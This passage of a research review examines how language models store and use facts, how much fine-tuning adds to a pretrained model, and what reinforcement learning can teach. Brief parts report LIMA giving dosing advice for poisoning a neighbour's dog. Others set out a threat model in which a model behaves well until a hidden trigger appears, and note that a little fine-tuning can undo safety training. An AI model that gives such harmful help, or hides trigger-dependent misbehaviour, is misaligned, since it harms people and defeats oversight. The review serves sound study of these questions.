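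Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, to control what it had seen. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, but always with the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest model could name the person from the description 96.7% of the time, but could give the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, prompting with the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models, more paraphrases and a bigger dataset didn't help.

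When the fact was in the prompt, all four sizes of GPT-3, including one with only 350 million weights, reversed it in 97% to 100% of cases. So the models could reverse a fact they were given, but not one they had stored.

Berglund and colleagues offer a tentative explanation based on the training loss. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. It could also store information about A that the model can retrieve from B, but the loss on that sentence doesn't reward this. But when the sentence is in the prompt, the model can copy either name from it.

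Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. Accuracy on reversals was nearly perfect with the whole training set in the prompt, but close to zero after plain fine-tuning. However, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the invented facts formed a coherent system of categories and properties, perhaps because other facts in the system led to the same answer.

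Their remedy has a model read the facts in its prompt and write out reversals and other inferences, which the researchers add to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model was then nearly as accurate on reversals as a model with the facts in its prompt. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, reversing the word order but keeping names intact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise found that training on both orders largely removes the gap, and attributed the failure to word order rather than a poor understanding of inverse relations.

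These repairs may work one fact at a time. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions by filling in words hidden during training. Their internal representations of a fact and its reverse were still far apart, as if the model had stored two entries. If that is typical, the training adds the missing entries but leaves the model just as likely to store its next fact in only one direction.

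Current models do much better on real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article up to the point where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

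This is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because a real fact may well appear in both orders in the training data. In multiple-choice questions, the reversed version was no harder than the original. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a multiple-choice question puts the candidate names in the prompt, so a model that stored the fact in only one direction could still answer by starting from each name and checking it in that direction.

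Written reasoning could help in the same way, by producing candidates to check, but it may not help at all if no suitable candidate comes up. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning helps a model use evidence it already has, but doesn't guarantee that the model will recall a fact from its weights when the question is reversed.

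### Facts that a model has to write down first

A model may also fail to use a fact that it can recall. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), small models learned the biographies of 100,000 invented people, with several wordings for each biography. The models could then state a person's university major about 98% of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors a "luckiness" score and fine-tuned the models to judge which of two people had the luckier major. They then tested the models on people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning comparisons.

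| How the model answered | Accuracy after training on 50,000 people |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commoner answer | 50.5% |
| At once | 53.9% |
| At once, after training that included written-out majors | 55.0% |
| After writing down both majors | 99.6% |

The models had learned the scores, since they were almost always right once the majors were written down. But practice at writing the majors down did not teach them to answer without doing so. The same problem was milder on an easier task, judging whether someone was born in an even month. Without writing the month down, a model needed 10,000 training examples to reach 76% accuracy, although there are only twelve months to learn. With 50,000 examples it reached 95%.

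GPT-4 could state the birth dates of celebrities born between 1900 and 1910 in 99% of cases, but when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it to compare those dates, it was right 52.3% of the time. It could tell whether two numbers in its prompt had an even sum without writing out the sum, so the difficulty lies in using a stored fact.

Frontier models have since overcome the simplest form of this limit. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models for immediate answers to questions such as the age at which Rosalind Franklin died plus the number of crusades. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. When the models also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%. Gemini's figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning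 as wrong, but some reasoning may have stayed hidden.

Models can now do more steps without writing them out, though the number is still small. Training scale appears to matter. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), base models with up to 8 billion weights could not reliably link two facts without writing out the steps, even when both facts were in the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two facts learned in fine-tuning, but could sometimes combine one of them with a fact from pretraining.

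Writing also helps a model recall single facts, even though there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The filler contained no useful information, but the extra tokens gave the model more computation. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler lowered accuracy.

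The rest of the benefit came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. Giving the model a short list of these facts with its reasoning switched off recovered most of the gain. But the final answer was wrong more often when the model had invented some of the facts, so chain of thought can also carry a mistake into the answer.

These experiments show that a model can use facts in its prompt more flexibly than facts in its weights. It can read a fact in the prompt in either order and compute with it immediately. Recalling a fact from its weights depends on cues like those that came before the fact in training, and the model often has to write the fact out before it can do anything else with it. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models optimised for reasoning had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of those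 they hadn't stored.

A prompt can usefully hold only a limited amount of data. Lampinen and colleagues put only an eighth of their largest datasets into the prompt because the models did worse when the prompt got too long.

### A shortcut that fine-tuning made stronger

Fine-tuning, the usual alternative to prompting, can make a fault worse than it is in the prompted model. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences use the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "The managers near the scientist resigned" and "The scientist resigned", because the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

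The researchers used RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks. The prompt put a blank between the two sentences, and the model filled it with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers tested the model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 512 examples per answer, then did the same for two related tasks. HANS, PAWS and Scramble are test sets on which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

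| Test | Prompt only | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, weights kept close to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs (MNLI) | 51.1 | 84.3 | 82.7 |
| HANS | 62.6 | 54.8 | 60.2 |
| PAWS | 51.8 | 29.6 | 37.1 |
| Scramble | 64.7 | 50.1 | 55.4 |

Fine-tuning made the model far better at the ordinary task but worse on all three tests of the shortcut. The training examples contained few or no cases where the shortcut fails, so training didn't discourage the model from using it. Penalizing the weights for moving away from their pretrained values recovered part of the lost performance on those tests but slightly reduced accuracy on the ordinary task.

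The prompted model was poor at the ordinary task, so some of its apparent resistance may come from outputting "yes" less often. RoBERTa is also very small and old. Still, a developer who tested only on ordinary examples would have seen only improvement.

### Wording, and programs that write prompts

Sensitivity to small changes in wording would make prompting an unreliable fix, but it now seems to be a minor problem for factual questions. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with natural rephrasings, across all 13 models with and without reasoning. None of their 104 statistical tests showed a significant effect. The tests compared overall performance, however, so a model could still get different questions right under each wording. They also don't show whether a model answers the same easy question correctly every time.

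The layout of a prompt can still make a large difference. On the questions that add two facts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% with no worked examples. Repeating the question five times raised the score to 84.7%, and Greenblatt doesn't know why. Few users would think of doing that. A tester who didn't try it would have underestimated the model by 20 points.

Programs can search for better prompts automatically. *GEPA* (2025) describes one that records a model's attempts at a task, including its reasoning and the output of any tools. A language model reads these records, describes what went wrong and proposes a revised prompt. The program tests the proposals and combines lessons from prompts that did well on different examples. These records carry much more information than the single number that reinforcement learning usually gets from each attempt.

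In one comparison, GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, made 24,000 attempts. The prompt optimiser *GEPA* improved faster and finished with a substantially higher score. It also beat MIPROv2, then the leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. *GEPA* changes only the prompt, so the model must already have been able to do whatever the better prompts got it to do. Some of the gains from a modest amount of reinforcement learning may therefore also come from drawing out abilities the model already had. The comparison is weak evidence about the much larger training runs that developers now use.

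### Which failures a prompt fixes

A prompt can fully fix a failure only when the model has the needed ability but doesn't use it. In that case, nothing needs to be removed from the weights, and a developer who controls the prompt can leave the prompt in place. With other failures, the fault remains and a prompt can at best work around it.

| Kind of failure | What a good prompt can do | Main limit |
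|---|---|---|
| Ability present but unused | Fix it | The prompt has to be there every time |
| Missing knowledge | Work around it by supplying the fact | Someone has to find the fact |
| Missing skill | Little, unless the model can do the task in smaller steps | The model must be able to do each step |
| Wrong rule, such as one-way storage of facts | Work around it in the cases the prompt covers | The rule still applies everywhere else |
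| Human error learned correctly | Make the right answer more likely | The model must have learned the right answer too |
| Unwanted tendency | Suppress it | Other text in the conversation can bring it back |

Someone also has to know that a workaround is needed. GPT-4 could have named Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son if the prompt had mentioned that she was Tom Cruise's mother, but a user who knew that would not have needed to ask.

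## How much fine-tuning adds to a pretrained model

Lin and colleagues needed only three worked examples to make a base model answer like an assistant, so much of what an assistant does must already be in the base model. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more general claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. For example, a base model can continue a question in the style of a textbook, a forum joke or a patient answer, and on this view later training mostly teaches it to choose the patient answer.

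People have drawn opposite conclusions about inherited failures from the idea that later training only selects among things the model already knows. The failures might be easy to fix because training only has to select, or they might remain because it can't do more than that.

### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if later training mostly teaches style, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a Meta base model with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples containing about 750,000 tokens. Most examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, and the researchers wrote 200. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all used the same helpful tone. They trained the resulting model, LIMA, without preference learning or reinforcement learning.

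Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 prompts with those of five other models:

| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither clearly better | LIMA worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

LIMA's answers matched or were preferred to GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The Alpaca result is arguably more informative, because Alpaca started from the same base model as LIMA and was fine-tuned on 52 times as many examples.

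A further experiment gives the hypothesis its best support. The researchers had fine-tuned LIMA only on single exchanges, and it failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After they added 30 dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught a model how conversation works, so it must have learned most of that earlier.

### What the comparison measured

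The 43% includes ties. A critical forum post titled *MetaAI* estimates that without them LIMA would have lost to GPT-4 by 71% to 29%. One commenter replied that this was not a bad result, because GPT-4 was the best model available at the time. The post also objects that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks and tested only LIMA on their 30 safety prompts. LIMA responded safely to 80% of those prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wanted to quieten a neighbour's dog by putting something in its food, LIMA gave advice on dosing.

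A bigger problem is that people and models judging answers may reward style more than content. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained models on simply the 1,000 longest responses from standard datasets. GPT-4 and PaLM-2, used as judges, rated these models higher than models trained on LIMA's curated set.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, compared judges' preferences with accuracy. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On new problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24% of the time, even though the LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the GSM8K copy 46.5%. But on questions that required linking two facts, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate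 copy.

The LIMA study therefore supports the hypothesis for conversational manner, where quality depends largely on style. It provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning on a thousand examples can make a model calculate correctly.

### How accuracy grows with more examples

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned base models on one task at a time, with up to 10,000 examples. They found that accuracy $P$, in percent, rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

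$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The curve gives 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after all 7,500 in the training set. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies accuracy by about 1.35, compared with only 1.10 for coding, where $b$ is 23.43. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since the maths curve would pass 100% at roughly 280,000 examples.

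GPT-4o also sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes stopped decreasing after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept decreasing. Zhou and colleagues saw no improvement when they increased the data for a 7-billion-weight model up to 16-fold, but they used ChatGPT to grade helpfulness. The two results are compatible if helpfulness grades mostly reflect style.

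A curve that rises with more fine-tuning examples might show a model using an old ability more reliably rather than learning a new one. Raghavendra and colleagues tested more directly whether fine-tuning adds knowledge, using 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended. They fine-tuned the model on each event and then asked questions that needed one more step, such as one about the father of the artist who had Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. Accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. For a copy first trained on multi-step questions about older facts, it rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can therefore add some knowledge, which is consistent with the word "almost" in the hypothesis.

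### Separating word choice from the rest

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model's output layer $W$ turns its final internal state $h$ into a score for every token, $Wh$. They froze everything below that layer in a base model and trained an adjustment $\Delta W$ to match the token probabilities of the chat version. The adjustment can change which token the model picks, but not what the lower layers compute from a given text.

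| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved | Toxicity score | Score for harmful answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 0.77 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 42% |
| Base model with adjusted output layer | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 66% |
| Chat version | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 68% |

On average across the 7B and 13B models, the adjustment reproduced all of the improvement in safety and toxicity, 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths. For example, on one maths problem the adjusted model copied the chat version's step-by-step layout and got three subtotals right, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to make $894, where the chat version got $694.

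Fine-tuning on LIMA's thousand examples taught the base model to respond like an assistant but made it no safer on these tests. Only 13 of the examples showed how to refuse a request. A small dataset may well fix the fault it targets, but it won't necessarily fix others.

The division between superficial and deep changes is debatable. Llama 2 7B's output layer contains about 130 million weights, so a superficial change can still be very large. Some of the 58% may also come from the step-by-step layout, since writing out the steps helps a model calculate.

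### The shortest program that reaches a score

The three tests so far used different measures of how superficial fine-tuning is: the number of examples, the growth of accuracy, and the place in the network where the change happens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces them with the length of a computer program. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a target score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score on average:

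$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Now let the program use a model with weights $\theta$, without counting the model towards the program's length. Write $P_\theta$ for a program with this access:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference is the information that the model contains about the task:

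$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

A program that solved 90% of grade-school maths problems without a language model would presumably be very long, since it would need code to interpret English. With a good model, the program might need only a prompt and a few lines of code. The hypothesis is then that for many tasks of practical interest, $C(T_\delta)$ is large and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is small.

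Nobody can compute these minimums, but the length of any program that works is an upper bound. The researchers built programs that contained a prompt, a set of training examples or a small set of extra weights. They compressed the text with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. They did not count standard software libraries toward a program's length.

On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which were the script that runs the model, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs hardly improved on this, so a much higher score may take far more information. LIMA and the power law can therefore both be right, because a short program may be enough for a good score even when a better score needs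 a long one.

With randomly initialised weights, the best program for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 reached 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best program reached 67.6%, but it was about 5 million bits long. For the smaller SmolLM3, reaching the pretrained model's best score took a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of the model's own weights. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference, and SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%. Pretraining thus made a good score possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. Some of that reduction probably comes from practice, because both models' post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

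### The argument from little information

These results suggest a general argument that fine-tuning can't repair serious faults:

1. Fine-tuning adds little information to a model.
2. Correcting a deep failure takes a lot of information.
3. So fine-tuning can't correct a deep failure.

The evidence for the first premise shows that a little information is often enough, not that fine-tuning can't add more. In Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 32 billion weights could store 8 gigabytes, and 151 kilobytes is about 0.002% of that. A developer who needs to add more can use more data.

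The second premise confuses two meanings of "deep". A failure may be deep because it affects almost everything a model does, or because its correction takes a long description. A failure that is deep in the first sense may still have a short correction. A base model's failure to follow instructions affects nearly every request, yet Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) corrected much of it with three handwritten rules in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the response, penalised repetition and shifted the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Llama 2 7B's responses beat those of an instruction-tuned copy 2.4% of the time without the rules and 24.4% of the time with them, where 50% would mean equal quality.

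Such a short correction works because the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, but gives those responses too little probability for them to appear. It gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than another instruction's response 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned copy.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a way to measure how much useful information a model takes from its training examples:

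$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The first term adds up the model's loss on each of $n$ examples, measured just before it trains on that example. The second term is the total loss that the finished model, with weights $\theta^*$, would have on $n$ new examples. Suppose a model trains on 100 examples, and its loss is 4, 2 and 1 bits on the first three and 0.1 bits on each of the rest. The first term is then 16.7 bits. If the finished model's loss is 0.1 bits on each new example, the second term is 10 bits, so the model has absorbed 16.7 − 10 = 6.7 bits.

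Very few bits may be enough if the model already has the right rule and fine-tuning only has to select it. If 1,024 rules are equally plausible and an example fits only one of them, that example removes 10 bits of uncertainty, even if its answer is only "yes". *Bits That Count*, an experimental study with the same measure, found that drawing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to produce a large part of a model's best performance.

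So the second premise fails for unused abilities. It probably also fails for many human errors where the model has also learned the right answer, because "answer as a specialist would" is a short correction for thousands of myths. The premise holds for a long list of unrelated missing facts, because no short rule can generate them. A million facts at 20 bits each come to 2.5 megabytes, but fine-tuning data can easily contain that much, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the amount of information alone.

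The amount of fine-tuning needed to correct a fault depends on the base model as well as the fault. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 written-out solutions from DeepSeek R1 was enough to recover substantial reasoning performance in a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. Versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, although their loss on held-out examples fell.

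### When a short correction isn't enough

Task complexity measures the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, so a particular training method can fail to find even a tiny correction.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) limited training to 13 numbers, 26 bytes in total. Fixed random matrices and the model's own weights determined how those numbers altered the network. Reinforcement learning raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83%, so it didn't find a 26-byte change that was enough for 91%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning reached 84%.

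Morris and colleagues think this is because a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant information, and nothing marks which parts make the answer right. In reinforcement learning, a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, but all of that information is about whether the attempt succeeded. Four attempts at each of 7,500 problems over three passes provide at most 90,000 bits.

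Some of the gain may come from format, because under a different setup in the same paper, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. But in that setup, training 13 parameters also raised its score on a set of competition problems from 30.0% to 54.5%, which is harder to explain by format.

Developers can also miss a short correction because they haven't tried the right method. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have sometimes drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release.

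Even if training finds a correction, it may not hold on new inputs. The score in the definition of task complexity is an average over a fixed distribution. If puzzles like the one about the notebook and the pen make up one in 200 test problems, a program can score 99.5% while getting all of those puzzles wrong. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about training. A rule that saves $\Delta$ bits of loss on a fraction $\pi$ of inputs improves the average loss by only $\pi\Delta$, so a correction for rare inputs barely lowers it.

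Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B only on poems, and the model then followed many other kinds of instructions. It kept to the style of its training data only when a request resembled the ones it had trained on. Narrow fine-tuning can therefore produce a general assistant, but a correction trained on one kind of question may not apply to others.

### Cheap to fix or out of reach

Zhou and colleagues conclude that their work shows the potential of a simple approach to the complex problems of alignment. *MetaAI* explains that if the hypothesis were true, a developer might build a safe and competent question-answering system by pretraining on the whole internet and then fine-tuning on a curated set of safe, competent answers.

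The post itself rejects that conclusion. It describes a base model as a mixture of many kinds of writers, some of them harmful, because harmful people wrote some of the text on the internet. A deceptive writer could produce every answer in the fine-tuning set and misbehave later, so the examples can't rule that writer out. According to the post, reinforcement learning might escape the problem because it stops the model from being a pure predictor. One commenter objected that eliminating bad responses was never part of the hypothesis.

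The pessimistic argument applies to faults that have no chance to appear in the training examples, and we can't tell from it how common those faults are. Suppose a careless writer is half as likely as a careful one to give each of the safe answers. After ten examples, the odds that the writer is careless rather than careful have fallen by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about a thousand. But if a writer would answer just as the careful one does until some trigger appears, examples without the trigger don't change the odds between the two. Examples that include the trigger would remove the difficulty, but no one knows what the trigger is.

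A short correction may make a fault rare on ordinary inputs, and an equally short change to the same model may bring it back. Chen, Perin and colleagues found that safety is easy to restore as well as to lose. They took a model after a little further fine-tuning had undone its safety training, attached their adjusted output layer, and recovered 88% of the effect.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* suggests using its measure of task complexity to estimate how much easier a model's weights make a harmful task. The same measure could show whether training has removed a failure or only suppressed it. If training has removed the failure, the shortest program that brings it back should be about as long as the shortest one that produces it in a similar model that never had it. If training has only suppressed the failure, a much shorter program will be enough.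 Experiments can give only upper bounds on these lengths, so they can show that a short program brings a failure back, but they can't prove that no short program does.

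## Whether post-training can supply missing knowledge and skills

Most short corrections that work bring out something the model already has. There is a mathematical argument that training on rewards can't add a fact or skill the model lacks.

### The reweighting argument

Preference learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Suppose training could freely choose the probability of every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The best choice would then be

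$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ scales the penalty, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best choice, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

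$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The model $\pi$ now appears only in the last term. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

The ideal model thus multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If right answers have a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 148 for $\beta = 0.2$ and about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

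| Chance of a right answer before training | Ideal result, β = 0.2 | Ideal result, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.3% | 99.96% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

No finite reward can introduce an answer that the starting model never gives. Faults that raters don't notice survive because, under the formula, two responses with equal rewards keep the same ratio of probabilities. If raters can't tell a myth from the truth, the myth stays as common relative to the truth as it was before.

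### Where training departs from the formula

The case in the bottom row of the table doesn't arise in practice, because a language model gives every token, and therefore every possible text, some positive probability. But training still has to find the right answer, and real training can do much worse at this than the formula implies. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per problem during training. At a success rate of 0.01%, all eight would fail 99.92% of the time. The common algorithms learn by comparing attempts at the same problem, so they learn nothing when all eight fail.

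Real training can also raise a rare answer's probability above the formula's limit. Many developers drop the penalty, as Yue and colleagues did, which removes that limit. Others keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. With $\beta = 0.2$, an answer that starts at 0.01% reaches 1.5% after the first ideal round and 69% after the second.

More importantly, the formula treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on easy problems changes its answers to hard ones. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, it might learn to solve it by training on other problems, without ever being rewarded for solving that one. The formula can't rule this out, so only experiments can settle the dispute over what reinforcement learning adds.

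### Adding facts

The reweighting argument doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, because the developer supplies text that the model might never have written. Raghavendra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach Llama 3 8B about recent news, with partial success. This is difficult partly because a model can store a fact in a form that later training can't use.

Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) tested whether fine-tuning can teach a model to answer questions about facts it memorized in pretraining. Small models were pretrained on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned on questions about half of those people and tested on the same questions about the other half. A model that had seen each biography in only one wording could recite the biographies but failed most of the test questions. A model that had seen several wordings of each biography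 answered nearly all of them. Probes of the networks' activity suggested that a model trained on one wording ties a fact to the words that precede it in the biography, whereas a model trained on several ties it to the person's name.

So the fine-tuned model had the facts and had learned the question format, but still couldn't connect them. Rewording biographies in the pretraining text worked, and rewording those of some people also helped with questions about others. Developers now reword pretraining text at scale. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* uses Nemotron-CC, a web corpus that a language model has partly rewritten. According to Nvidia, models with 8 billion weights scored 3 and 7 points higher after training on it than after training on two other well-known corpora. Nemotron-CC also excludes poor text, so the rewriting explains only part of the gain.

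Fine-tuning a model on facts it has never seen can also make it less accurate on other questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), an earlier study, Gekhman and colleagues first checked which questions Google's PaLM 2 could already answer. They then fine-tuned it on sets of equal size with different shares of new facts. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions, roughly in proportion to the number of new facts learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of these added errors, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

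A plausible explanation is that training on each new fact also trains the model to guess, because it has to state something its weights don't yet support. If so, the harm comes from how developers present new facts and may be avoidable. Later work, such as the written-out inferences of Lampinen and colleagues and the multi-step practice of Raghavendra and colleagues, has mostly helped models learn facts in a form they can use. It doesn't settle whether a model that learned a million new facts this way would also make up more false ones.

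### Skills that pretraining left out

Skills seem harder than facts to add after pretraining. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used synthetic grade-school maths problems to study error correction, the skill of noticing and retracting a wrong step. A model pretrained only on error-free solutions didn't have this skill. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on solutions with mistakes and corrections failed to teach it. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu attributes this failure to how much a model must change to learn a new skill. Fine-tuning all the weights also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining, and he regards training of that length as continued pretraining.

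This seems to conflict with the 15-point gain in Qwen2.5's maths score from training just 13 numbers. The results probably differ because Qwen2.5 could already solve many such problems, while the model in Part 2.2 had never seen a correction. Commercial models are more like Qwen2.5, because the web contains many examples of people correcting themselves. Yue and colleagues found long, reflective solutions among the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, before any reinforcement learning. Part 2.2 therefore shows what happens when a skill is absent, but not that any particular base model lacks error correction.

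Part 4.2 looks for a basic skill that web text fails to teach. Each prompt gives three people's birth years, adds three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asks for Bob's year with no intermediate steps allowed. Guessing among the three years is right 33.3% of the time. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The models could retrieve a directly stated year at least 99.1% of the time. When they had to infer the year from another person's, almost all of them scored within 5 percentage points of guessing. Only the 8-billion-weight Transformers, the standard kind of language model, did better, at about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

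Allen-Zhu advises mixing reasoning examples with the other text from early in pretraining onward, instead of saving them for midtraining or later. Simple two-step questions should appear well before the trillion-token mark, so that training can prepare the network for reasoning while adding knowledge.

The advice is reasonable but goes further than the test supports. The test used base models, so the scores show a gap but don't show that later training couldn't fill it. The argument that it couldn't rests on Part 2.2 and on the finding in Part 3.2 that models struggle to compute with stored facts unless they write them down. Larger models can also manage several steps without writing, as Greenblatt found, and a model that is allowed to write "Ann" first can split the problem into two easy ones.

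Qi and colleagues post-trained models with 1 billion weights. Reinforcement learning helped more when the model had seen more mathematical text before post-training. When the model had seen none, reinforcement learning sometimes left it worse than fine-tuning alone did.

### Counting attempts

Researchers usually judge whether reinforcement learning adds an ability by giving both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. The measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

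$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

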